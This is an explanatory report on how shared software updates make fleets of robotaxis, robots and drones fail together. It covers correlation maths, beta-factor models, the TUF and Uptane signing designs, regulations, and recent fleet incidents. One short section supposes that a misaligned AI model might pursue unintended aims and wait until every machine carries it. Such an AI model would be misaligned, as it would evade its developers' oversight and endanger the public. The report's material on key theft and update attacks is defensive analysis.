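# Fleet-wide software updates as a shared point of failure for robots, vehicles and drones

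## What fleets share and how failures become correlated

A fleet is a set of machines that one organisation operates or updates as a group. Examples include one company's robotaxis, the robot arms that one manufacturer services in hundreds of factories, and the drones that an army flies with one control program. The machines in a fleet increasingly run the same software and the same AI models, and many receive both through over-the-air updates, which are sent over a wireless network. An operator can therefore repair thousands of machines remotely in days, but a single bad component sent the same way can damage them all. Engineers call the failure of several machines from one cause a common-cause failure.

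Take Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars have no driver on board to step in. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, describe how robotaxi fleets of this type work, and from their account one can list what each car has in common with the others:

- hardware: the same sensors and computers, fitted to a few vehicle models
- firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that runs its hardware, for instance in the control units for braking and steering
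- driving software, which perceives the road, predicts what others will do, plans a path and carries it out
- the AI models inside that software, such as the neural network that recognises pedestrians
- high-definition maps, and the calibration data for the sensors
- a cloud service that hands out the maps and the updates
- signing keys, the secret numbers with which a developer marks an update as its own so that the cars will accept it
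- people: the staff of the depots, and the remote operators who help cars from a distance

Each of these is a shared component, meaning that many machines depend on it. Sharing is limited because fleets mix model years, sensor suites and computers, so an operator has to fit each update package to the build of the car. But some update designs increase sharing. A planner designed for a new kind of map may drive badly if the car still has the old one, so Bhattacharjee and Shi want code, maps, calibrations, models and driving policies to ship as one signed release that a car installs completely or not at all. This protects each car from mismatched parts, but it also means that all cars on a given release have the same version of nearly everything, including any faults. A release will usually contain some, since a fully self-driving prototype has perhaps 250 to 300 million lines of code, by Bhattacharjee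 and Shi's figures.

In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 robotaxis because their software could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates, and cars had run into them at low speed. Waymo fixed the problem with a software patch and a map update, which Bhattacharjee and Shi say the company installed at its central garage to keep software and sensors synchronized. The fix reached the fleet within weeks.

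Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,000 cars as of October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target is 8,000 for the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Industrial robots are far more numerous. About 5 million were at work in factories in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. By IFR's count, makers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. These robots are spread across many makers and owners worldwide, and no single update reaches all of them. The possible size of a common-cause failure depends on how many robots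 get their software from one maker, and the world totals give only an upper limit on that number. Military drones are even harder to count because armed forces seldom publish how many aircraft run a given autopilot. Many drones also fly only once, so the number an army buys in a year can be much larger than the number it has ready on any one day.

### Fault, compromise and misalignment

A shared component can do harm because of a fault, a compromise or misalignment. A fault is a mistake in writing, training, configuring or installing the component. A compromise is a change an attacker makes to the software, keys or servers. Misalignment means that an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

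Faults, compromises and misalignment are easy to confuse. A vision model that overlooks a chain across a driveway has a fault, because hitting the chain serves no aim. If a thief steals a signing key and sends out a model trained to crash cars, that is a compromise, regardless of the model's aim. A failure is misalignment when nobody broke in and the machinery works, and the problem is what the model is trying to achieve.

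The timing of the harm depends on its source. A fault causes harm when circumstances trigger it, while an attacker can choose the moment and wait until every machine has the bad version. A misaligned model might in principle wait as well, though whether any model could do this across a fleet is much more speculative.

A shared failure can stop the machines or redirect them to serve another aim. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be one software update away from hostile use. In their example, an attacker could disable self-driving cars to create traffic jams, or instruct them to cause collisions.

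Redirecting a machine is harder than stopping it, because the sensors, planner and motors must all keep working while something gives them a new goal. A random mistake will much more often break a machine, or make it do its usual job badly (as with the chains and gates), than give it a coherent new task. So faults mostly cause machines to stop or malfunction, while redirecting them requires an attacker or a misaligned model.

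Stopping can have serious consequences, though. Designers of safety-critical systems normally choose in advance a safe state that the machine falls back to when something breaks, and for many machines that state is "off". Govardhan Rao (2026) notes in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that some systems cannot just shut down and need an intermediate state, as when an aircraft falls back on analog controls. A stopped welding robot costs its owner money, but a car that stops in a freeway lane is dangerous, and a drone falls if it shuts down in flight.

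### Ten failures a year, or ten thousand at once

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 machines, each with a 0.001 probability of failing in a given year, so that 10 fail per year on average. If the failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure doesn't change the probability of another's, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) is about 3. In most years, between 4 and 16 machines fail, and an operator can plan staff and spare parts for that range.

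If all failures instead come from one shared cause, which has a probability of 0.001 per year and makes all 10,000 machines fail together, the average is still 10 failures per year. But nothing fails in a typical year, and the whole fleet fails about once in a thousand years.

These two fleets have the same average, but they differ in how well people can respond to the failures. If recovery crews can clear 50 cars a day, they need only a morning for 10 broken cars but 200 days for 10,000. Harm to other people can also grow faster than the number of broken machines, since a few stalled cars are a nuisance but a few thousand in one city may block ambulances.

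Real fleets lie somewhere between the two cases, and one number can describe where: the pairwise correlation r, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when all machines always fail together. Write N for the number of machines and q for the yearly failure probability of each. Count a machine as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The variance of that count, which is the square of its standard deviation, is q(1 − q). The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance term for every ordered pair of machines. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and each adds rq(1 − q). Together:

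Variance of the number of failures = Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With N = 10,000, q = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the bracket comes to about 101 and the variance to about 1,009, so the standard deviation is about 32. A correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most statistical work, multiplies the standard deviation by ten here because a fleet of this size has nearly 100 million ordered pairs and each adds a little to the variance. Given that one machine has failed, the chance that any given other machine fails in the same year rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

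The table applies the formula to fleets of increasing size, with q fixed at 0.001. The first and last rows use Waymo's present and planned fleet sizes only as examples of scale.

| Machines | Average failures per year | Standard deviation, r = 0 | Standard deviation, r = 0.01 | Standard deviation, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 2.0 | 13 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 63 | 632 |

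When failures are independent, larger fleets are more predictable, because the spread falls from half the average at 4,000 machines to less than a quarter at 20,000. When failures are correlated with r = 0.01, the spread stays at about 3.2 times the average however many machines the operator adds. This is the main reason experience with small fleets is a poor guide to large ones.

The value of r does not determine how bad the worst year is. A standard deviation of 32 fits a fleet in which about 110 machines fail in one year out of eleven and none fail in the other ten. It also fits a fleet that usually has 10 failures a year but loses all 10,000 machines once in 100,000 years. The first operator would learn about the problem within a decade or so, but the second would almost certainly never see it in the records and would have to find it by examining what the machines share.

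### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis, in plants that install two or three of the same item so that one can fail safely. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. In his account, looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Many of the things Waymo's cars have in common are coupling factors.

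The most widely used way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Fleming introduced in the nuclear industry in 1974. It divides the failure rate λ of each unit into an independent part and a common part, and beta (β) is the fraction that is common:

Independent failure rate = (1 − β)λ

Common failure rate = βλ

Fleming's example, which Govardhan Rao works through, was a pair of emergency diesel generators, at least one of which had to run for 100 hours. Each failed at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and operating data put beta, the share of failures with a common cause, at 0.133. The independent failure rate is therefore 0.000867 per hour and the common-cause rate 0.000133. If nobody repairs a generator during the 100 hours, the chance of losing both is about 0.9% if all failures are independent and about 2.0% if some have a common cause. Common-cause failures account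 for most of that 2.0%, even though they are only 13% of each generator's failures.

The contrast grows with more spare units. *Common Cause Failure*, a set of course notes, gives an example with ten components that each fail with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. With a beta of only 0.01, it is about 10⁻⁴. Redundancy then makes total failure about 100 times less likely than the failure of a single component, rather than 10¹⁸ times.

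For a fleet, beta is almost equal to r when q is small. If beta is 0.01, the fleet of 10,000 has a yearly chance of total failure of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. This fleet is the second of the two that shared a standard deviation of 32.

A fleet operator who lacks data can estimate beta with the safety standard IEC 61508, which uses a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. Rausand gives the resulting range as 0.5% to 5% for computing units and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices that act, such as valves. Measured values can be of the same order of magnitude. In recent American nuclear data, about 1.07% of failure events in paired motor-driven pumps disabled both pumps, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

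These percentages shouldn't be applied to fleet software, because they describe hardware that wears out mostly on its own schedule. A software defect is present in every copy from the first day, so beta could be close to 1 for software failures. Where the failure of one digital control system can disable many components, Ma and colleagues want analysts to model that dependence explicitly instead of relying on a fitted parameter. Another reason for caution is that most common-cause failures in the railway events Govardhan Rao analysed came from operations, while the standard's checklist concentrates on design. Sending out software updates, which robotaxi companies do all the time, is an operation.

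Rausand points out that the model is also limited because it allows a cause to hit only one unit or all of them, whereas a bad update may reach a tenth of a fleet before someone halts it. A shared cause also doesn't have to make every unit fail at once. In his example, humidity threatens all the gas detectors in a room, but they may fail at widely separated times. Similarly, many Waymo cars shared a defect in handling chains and gates, but each had to encounter one before anything happened, which left time to notice the pattern and send a repair. The dangerous combination is a shared defect with a shared trigger, such as a date, a command from a server, or the installation of the update itself.

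The danger of a shared component depends on several things that beta does not measure. One is how the component fails, whether by accident or by attack, and how often this has happened. Another is whether the harm could go beyond stopped machines to machines that a person or an AI model has turned against people. The danger also depends on how much protection an operator gets from releasing updates in stages, running different software in different parts of the fleet, or keeping some machines off the network altogether.

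## How an update travels from developer to machine

Many of a fleet's shared components are part of its update channel, which is everything between the developer's code and the running machine: the build system, signing keys, servers and installer. A bad change early in the channel can reach the whole fleet, while one near the end may reach only one machine.

Uptane, a security standard for vehicle updates, gives the example of a supplier that has revised the software of a brake control unit. The supplier's engineers edit the source code, and a build server turns it into an image, the binary file that the unit runs. The supplier or the carmaker then signs the image. Signing software first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the image changes, and then combines the hash with the secret signing key. With H for the hash function:

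Signature = Sign(secret key, H(image))

Check = Verify(public key, H(image), signature), which gives yes or no

The car holds only the public key, which is enough to check signatures but not to make them. Someone who takes one car apart therefore can't sign updates for the others.

But a signature stays valid after the software is out of date, so an attacker who can't forge one could still send a car last year's image, with its security holes, and the check would succeed. Systems like Uptane therefore sign a small metadata file that contains the image's name, size and hash, a version number and an expiry date. Because the hash identifies the image exactly, the signature on the metadata protects the image too.

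The files then go to a distribution server. AI models and maps can make a package gigabytes in size, so operators often send only the differences from the previous version, as Bhattacharjee and Shi explain. In the car, a control unit that Uptane calls the Primary downloads and checks the files. It then passes them to the other units, the Secondaries, which check them again.

Installation waits until the car is parked and has enough power. Many control units have two memory partitions, so the unit can keep running from one while the installer writes the new version to the other. The unit then restarts from the new partition. A check in the startup code, called secure boot, blocks any firmware without a valid signature. A health check tests whether the new version works. If the check fails, the unit returns to the old partition (a rollback).

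Robots can use the same method. In the robotics forum thread *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, hadiaali asked how others update motor controllers without making a robot unusable. One reply recommended starting the new firmware once while keeping the old version as the default, and changing the default only after the new version passes its tests. If the robot freezes during the trial, switching it off and on restarts it with the old firmware.

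| Step | Who can change something | What a bad change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Developers and suppliers, or anyone with their passwords | Every machine that installs the release |
| Build server | Its administrators, or an intruder | The same machines, and reading the source code won't reveal the change |
| Signing and metadata | Holders of the signing keys | Every machine that accepts those keys, or only the ones the signer picks |
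| Distribution server | Staff of the hosting company | Every machine that downloads from it, but only by withholding or delaying files |
| Download | Whoever controls the network link | The machines on that link, in the same ways |
| Signature check, installation, restart | Someone with access to the machine | Usually one machine |
| Health check and rollback | The developers who wrote the check | The whole fleet, if the check passes a faulty version |

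The signing step matters most because machines accept any image with a valid signature, even if someone tampered with it before it was signed. Attackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers this way in 2020. After signing, an outsider who controls only servers or networks can do little more than block updates.

### Dividing the power to sign

If one key signs everything, whoever steals it can send any software to the whole fleet. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems of all kinds, divides this power among four roles. Each has its own keys and its own metadata file, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes:

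- root: lists the trusted keys for every role, and how many of them must sign
- targets: lists the images, with their sizes and hashes
- snapshot: lists the current version of every targets file, so that nobody can combine files from different dates
- timestamp: gives the hash of the newest snapshot file, and expires quickly, so that a machine notices if someone is withholding updates

A machine reads the timestamp file first, then the snapshot file, the targets file and the image. To replace the image, an attacker has to change the targets file, and the snapshot and timestamp files must then match it.

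In PEP 480, some of TUF's designers proposed the system for PyPI, Python's package index, and analyzed what a thief would gain from each key. The table follows their analysis and adds two pairs inferred from it. It assumes that the thief can also intercept the machines' traffic.

| Keys stolen | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hold machines on an old version until other metadata expire |
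| Snapshot | Nothing |
| Targets | Nothing |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hold machines on an old version, or show them files that never belonged together |
| Timestamp and targets | No more than with timestamp alone |
| Snapshot and targets | Nothing |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install any software |
| Root | Replace all the other keys, and so install any software |

This only helps if the keys are kept in different places. Python's *PEP 458*, a simpler plan for the same index, allows one online key to sign the timestamp, the snapshot and the package lists, because an intruder on the server would get separate keys too. The plan protects users from a malicious distribution server but not from a break-in at PyPI itself.

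TUF also allows threshold signatures, where a file counts as signed only if a minimum number of separate keys have signed it. Uptane's deployment guide suggests requiring five of eight keys for the root role, with each key kept offline by a different administrator, and three of four for the list of images. A threshold adds no protection when the keys are on a server that signs automatically, because an intruder there can use all of them.

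A signing threshold protects much better against independent key thefts than against thefts with a common cause. Suppose each of the eight root keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least five are stolen is about 56 × 0.01⁵, or five in a billion. But the beta-factor model applies to keys as well as to diesel generators. If one theft in a hundred has a cause that exposes all eight keys, such as a flaw in the hardware token that every administrator uses, the chance rises to about one in 10,000. Raising the threshold would hardly change that figure, but using different tokens and storage places would lower it. The threshold also means that if the administrators lose four of the eight keys, nobody can sign a new root file.

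### Uptane's two repositories

Carmakers need to give each car its own instructions quickly, which requires keys on an online server, but they also want to keep the most powerful keys offline. Uptane allows both by using two repositories, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, who set out to verify Uptane's security properties mathematically, say it is widely considered the next de facto standard for car updates.

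The Image repository lists every image that the carmaker or its suppliers have approved. People manage it, sign its targets file with offline keys, and update it perhaps every two weeks or every month. The Director repository is automated. When a car reports what it has installed, the Director looks the car up in an inventory database and signs a list of what each control unit should install next. A unit that performs full verification installs an image only if both repositories list it with the same size and hash.

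A thief who has the Director's online keys can send instructions to every car the Director serves, but can only tell these units to install images from the catalogue. The thief can still withhold a security fix or combine genuine images that don't work together, which may be enough to stop a car. Some small units perform only partial verification, checking the Director's targets file and nothing else. According to Uptane's guide, a thief who has the Director's targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network could install malicious software on those units.

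An attacker who steals a supplier's signing key needs other keys to do harm. If the attacker also controls the Image repository's online timestamp and snapshot keys, they can publish a malicious image immediately, but a unit that performs full verification won't install it until the Director instructs it to. If the attacker controls the Director too, they can compromise every unit whose software that supplier signs, in every vehicle model that uses those units. If the attacker has enough of the carmaker's own targets keys instead of the supplier's key, the same attack can reach all units.

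A thief who steals the root keys of one repository can replace that repository's keys and lock the carmaker out, but cannot fully control updates, because vehicles also check them against the other repository. The Uptane standard assumes that no attacker controls both repositories at the same time. That assumption is weaker if the same staff or cloud account runs both.

Recovery is slower than the original attack. The carmaker can revoke stolen Director keys with its offline root keys, but Uptane's guide still recommends manually updating every car, for instance at a dealership, partly because units with partial verification can't replace keys securely over the air and partly because someone should inspect the cars. A robotaxi company could do this as its cars return to their depots, but a maker with millions of private cars might need years, and some owners never respond to recalls.

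Uptane's protection against old versions also complicates legitimate rollbacks. Each image has a release counter, and units reject any image with a lower counter than the one they have. To return the whole fleet to the previous version, a carmaker has to give the old image a new counter and sign it again with offline keys. The guide calls this cumbersome but recommends it over leaving the counters unchanged, which would let an attacker who controls the Director bring back versions with known vulnerabilities.

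### A signed update can still be unsafe

A signature proves that someone with the key approved these exact bytes, but not that the software works or that the build server compiled the code the developers wrote. Both Waymo's release with the fault in handling chains and gates and an AI model that pursues the wrong aim would pass every check in TUF and Uptane. Uptane's scope excludes malware inside a trusted package and break-ins at the build system, and it suggests that users combine it with other tools.

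A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same image, bit for bit. Two teams can then compile the code separately and compare hashes. An intruder who wants to alter the image undetected has to corrupt both build servers in the same way, or a compiler that both teams use.

This works less well for AI models, because their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) come from training. Repeating a large training run is expensive and rarely gives identical weights. A second team can confirm which weights are in the package, but usually can't confirm that they came from the stated data and training code.

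Public logs guard against a different attack, in which someone with stolen keys sends a special version to a few chosen machines and nobody else ever sees it. The developer publishes the hash of every release in a list that anyone can copy and nobody can edit unnoticed, and machines refuse images that aren't on it, so the attacker has to leave public evidence. PEP 458 proposes a simpler method for Python, posting the hash of each snapshot on social media so that people can later check whether a file has changed. Bhattacharjee and Shi mention researchers who want to use distributed ledgers in the same way for vehicles. A log only detects a bad release, and somebody has to read it in time. If an update makes cars crash an hour after installation, the log will mostly help investigators, unless machines wait between the log entry and the installation.

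Requiring approval from several parties can prevent a bad release. Uptane lets a carmaker require signatures from several roles on the same image, such as the supplier's developers and its quality department, so one malicious employee can't release anything alone. But if all the approvers sign a hash from the same build server, they will approve whatever an intruder put there. The approvals protect much better if each party compiles the code itself, or at least tests the finished image on its own vehicles. Urgent security fixes also have to wait for the slowest approver.

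All three measures mainly defend against compromise. If every reviewer overlooks a fault, both builds will contain it, the log will record the faulty update, and all the signers will sign it. Operators have to test updates and release them in stages to limit the damage from such faults.

### Cars, factory robots and drones

Over-the-air updates are fairly new even for cars. In the National Academies' *Software Updates in Automotive Electronic Control Units* (2017), John Vangelov of Ford says that carmakers in the 1980s mostly fixed software by replacing the physical unit, and that mechanics began installing updates with diagnostic tools in the late 1990s. At the time of his talk, most of Ford's updates were still installed with such tools. Before delivering an update, Ford's system checked which parts the car had and withheld the update if it didn't recognise the combination.

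Many factory robots still get updates from a maintenance laptop. A technician downloads the image, connects a cable and runs the maker's installer. Some fleets use both cable and over-the-air updates. In hadiaali's fleet of mobile robots, the main computers update over the air, but the motor and safety controllers need a cable, which takes a full day for thirty robots. A compromised laptop can reach only the robots that someone connects it to. A bad image on the maker's server can still reach every robot, but far more slowly by cable than over the air. If only the laptop's installer checks the image's signature, and the robot doesn't, whoever controls the laptop can install anything.

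A drone often gets its firmware through ground control software, which runs on an operator's computer and is used to plan missions and command the drone. QGroundControl, a widely used open-source example, can load new firmware into a drone's autopilot over a USB cable. The autopilot may not check who made the firmware. ArduPilot, a common open-source autopilot, verifies signatures only if the owner has installed a special bootloader (the small program that starts the firmware) containing the right public keys. An attacker who controls one operator's computer can reach the drones that connect to it, and one who corrupts a release of the ground control software can reach every operator who installs that release. Either attacker may be able to misdirect drones without changing their firmware, because the ground control software can also tell them where to fly.

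### What the regulations require

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a new type of car needs approval under two United Nations regulations, Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates. Regulation 156 took effect on January 22, 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). It applies to updates made by cable in a workshop as well as wireless ones, as the software company itemis points out.

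For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, how it runs and whether it affects anything the approval covers. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update was adequately verified and validated, according to Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. According to a summary by Intecs Solutions (2021), an over-the-air update may run only if the car has enough power and can execute it safely, and the manufacturer must inform the user. If an update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

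Regulation 155 requires makers to manage cyber risks over a vehicle's whole life. According to SIP-adus (2021), a Japanese government programme on automated driving, the risk assessment must include servers, factories and services, and the certificates for a maker's cybersecurity and update management last three years. The responsible UN working group's agenda for April 2026 included both amendments to Regulation 155 and the software requirements in a regulation on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

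The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with software and a network connection, including factory robots. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. When the remaining obligations start on December 11, 2027, they will also have to distribute updates securely and provide security fixes without delay, normally free of charge. They will have to support a product for at least five years unless people are likely to use it for less time. Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default, with a way to opt out.

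None of the three laws requires a maker to release updates in stages or to run different software in different parts of a fleet. A carmaker that has tested and documented an update can comply with Regulation 156 and still send it to every car on the same night. The laws may slightly favour speed and uniformity. The Cyber Resilience Act requires fixes "without delay", and under Regulation 156 each software configuration that matters for approval has an identification number and needs its own records, so every extra variant adds paperwork.

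The laws also leave large gaps. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts type-approved cars because the UN rules cover them. It also exempts products made only for defence, so a military drone falls outside all three laws. The United States does not apply the UN regulations, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

### Replacing the signature algorithm

Everything in this system depends on signatures being mathematically hard to forge. If someone found a way to forge a common type of signature, every machine that accepts that type would be exposed, whoever made it, even if no keys were stolen. The algorithm is therefore a component that many fleets share. Thresholds don't help against this if all the keys use the same algorithm. According to Python's plan, extra offline keys add no protection against key recovery unless the algorithms differ. A root role could, for example, require one signature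 of an older type and one of a newer type.

A large enough quantum computer could forge the digital signatures commonly used today, so engineers already have reason to plan a switch. The United States published standards for replacements in 2024.

Switching to a new type of signature takes three steps on a machine with replaceable software. The developer first sends an update, signed the old way, that installs the new checking code and a new public key. For a while, the developer then signs every release both ways. Finally, the machines stop accepting the old signatures. Python's plan for replacing a hash algorithm is similar, and it includes a warning that programs that miss the transition can afterwards update only by turning verification off. Cars can also miss a transition, since some stay offline for long periods.

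On many machines, the code or key used to check software is fixed. Secure boot has to begin with something that no attacker can rewrite, so chip makers often put the first piece of startup code in read-only memory and record the public key, or its hash, in fuses that can change only once. This also prevents the manufacturer from changing them later. In some designs the bootloader can be rewritten, but engineers leave it alone because a failed write can make the machine unusable. Uptane's partial verification units have a related problem, since they have no fully secure way to revoke a signing key.

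New signatures are also larger. A signature of the common type Ed25519 takes 64 bytes and its public key 32. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main new American standard, needs 2,420 bytes for the signature and 1,312 for the key. Even the internal network that Vangelov describes, which carries about 500 kilobits per second, could send the signature in roughly 0.04 seconds. The difficulty is memory, because the smallest control units may not have room for the new code and its calculations. If the old algorithm fails, the owner of such a machine can stop updating it over any network, or replace the control unit by hand, as carmakers did in the 1980s.

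## Faults that hit whole fleets at once

Fleets have already failed together several times without any attacker. Sometimes the developer sent out a bad update. In other cases nobody had changed the software, and the machines failed because they all depended on the same remote service or followed the same built-in rule. Testing and staged release can catch a bad update, but they won't reveal a problem with a rule that every machine has followed for years.

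### Bad updates

In October 2025, Stellantis sent some of its Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids an over-the-air update for the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks. Afterwards the module sometimes failed to communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid drive, and the processor could then reset. In a moving car, a reset could cut drive power without warning. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which Stellantis filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, lists 24,238 affected cars. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* reports that some owners described engines shutting down on the highway and that others couldn't shift their cars out of park.

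The first complaints reached Stellantis on October 10. Four days later the regulator had more than 200, and the company opened an investigation. By October 17 Stellantis had stopped the power losses by changing a policy on its servers, though it was still working on a final remedy. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The company estimated that all 24,238 cars had the defect, but as of October 15 it had only 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to it, about one for every hundred cars. Some owners surely had trouble and didn't report it, so the true share of cars that had trouble is probably higher.

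The telematics module doesn't drive the car, and it could disable the drive only because of how another processor reacted to incomplete communication. An engineer who tested the module by itself would probably have missed this.

A fault in Airbus's A320 family appeared only under rare natural conditions. *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), from the law firm Clyde & Co, recounts that in October 2025 a JetBlue aircraft pitched down without a command from the pilots and diverted to Tampa, with 15 reported injuries. On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The fault was in one software version for the elevator aileron computer, which governs pitch and roll. In the worst case, corrupted data could move the elevators far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits,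 according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*.

About 6,000 aircraft needed the fix, more than half of the A320 family in service. Europe's aviation regulator gave airlines until November 30, two days after the announcement. The software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, ch-aviation (2025) reported, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus soon confirmed that the work was nearly complete, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

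One aircraft revealed a weakness that thousands had. Airbus was somewhat lucky, because a strong solar storm can raise radiation at cruising altitude for many aircraft at once, and could have triggered the defect across the fleet.

Waymo also sent out a bad update in 2025 that made cars break the law even though everything on board was working. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and it had caused no trouble with school buses. A release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified themselves as obstructing it and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars.

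Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. In October, the company noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause. It installed a correction in all its cars between November 5 and 17. By then they had received 12 citations related to the fault, but there were no collisions. About two months passed between the broad release and complete installation of the correction, compared with about a week for the Jeep stopgap.

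### Shared services and shared rules

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road for a reply and added to the congestion. The software had no new fault. Waymo had set the confirmation rule when its fleet was smaller, and the rule had worked in smaller outages.

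A simple queueing calculation shows how suddenly such a rule can break down. Let N be the number of cars, T the average time a car drives between requests, and μ the number of requests the staff can answer per hour. As long as N/T is comfortably below μ, cars hardly wait. Above μ, the staff are always busy. They release μ cars per hour, each of which drives for a time T before it asks again, so after a while:

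Cars driving = μT

Cars waiting = N − μT

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour (μ = 1,200). If each car asks for help once every two hours, the staff get 500 requests an hour and can easily keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask once every 15 minutes of driving, only 300 cars are driving at any moment, while the other 700 are stopped for about 35 minutes each. With 2,000 cars and the same staff, 300 would still be driving and 1,700 would be waiting.

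An operator can therefore shorten the queue of requests by taking cars off the road, hiring more staff, or making cars ask less often. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending out a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce the requests, but it also removes some of the human checking the rule was meant to provide.

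Waymo hasn't said how many cars got stuck. After hearing that the cars were obstructing emergency vehicles, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the company to remove them immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

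A similar stoppage occurred in China on the evening of March 31, 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze on the roads of Wuhan, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so perhaps a tenth of them stopped. The cause was still unclear in the first reports. Police reported no injuries and blamed an unspecified "system failure". Apollo Go's customer service cited network abnormalities, but EVMagz noted that Baidu had given no official cause. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected that a cloud communication problem or a software flaw had triggered the cars' "safe stop". If the analysts are right about the network, this failure needed no update either, though nobody outside Baidu can rule one out without a published investigation.

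*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers waited for hours and that videos appeared to show other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. Apollo Go suspended its service across the city and was gradually restarting it by April 2. The failure affected other robotaxi companies too, and for longer, because China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

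On May 25, 2026, 89 of about 1,000 light-show drones came down during a Vivid Sydney festival performance over Sydney's harbour. Of these, 83 landed in the water and six on a boardwalk, according to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, told LBC (2026) that the drones' positioning had become less accurate, so some had begun failsafe landings. The festival attributed the problem to "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off, according to GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*.

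Australia's transport accident investigator, ATSB (2026), classed the accident partly as a data-link failure and expected to finish its report in the last quarter of 2026. Until it publishes its findings, the only explanations come from the companies involved. These are plausible, since drones flying close together are exposed to the same radio interference and would presumably all follow the same landing rule, but they don't explain why nine drones in ten stayed up. GB News gives an industry estimate of 1,500 to 2,400 Australian dollars per drone, which puts the losses at roughly 130,000 to 215,000 dollars. The organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

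Investigators know more about an earlier accident at a drone show in Melbourne's Docklands, where the wind exceeded the drones' limit. According to ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*, the ground control software displayed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know it was on the screen, and the software couldn't warn that the wind was over the limit. Only the pilot could have kept the drones on the ground, so missing that one reading exposed all of them to the same wind.

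### Repairing a whole fleet

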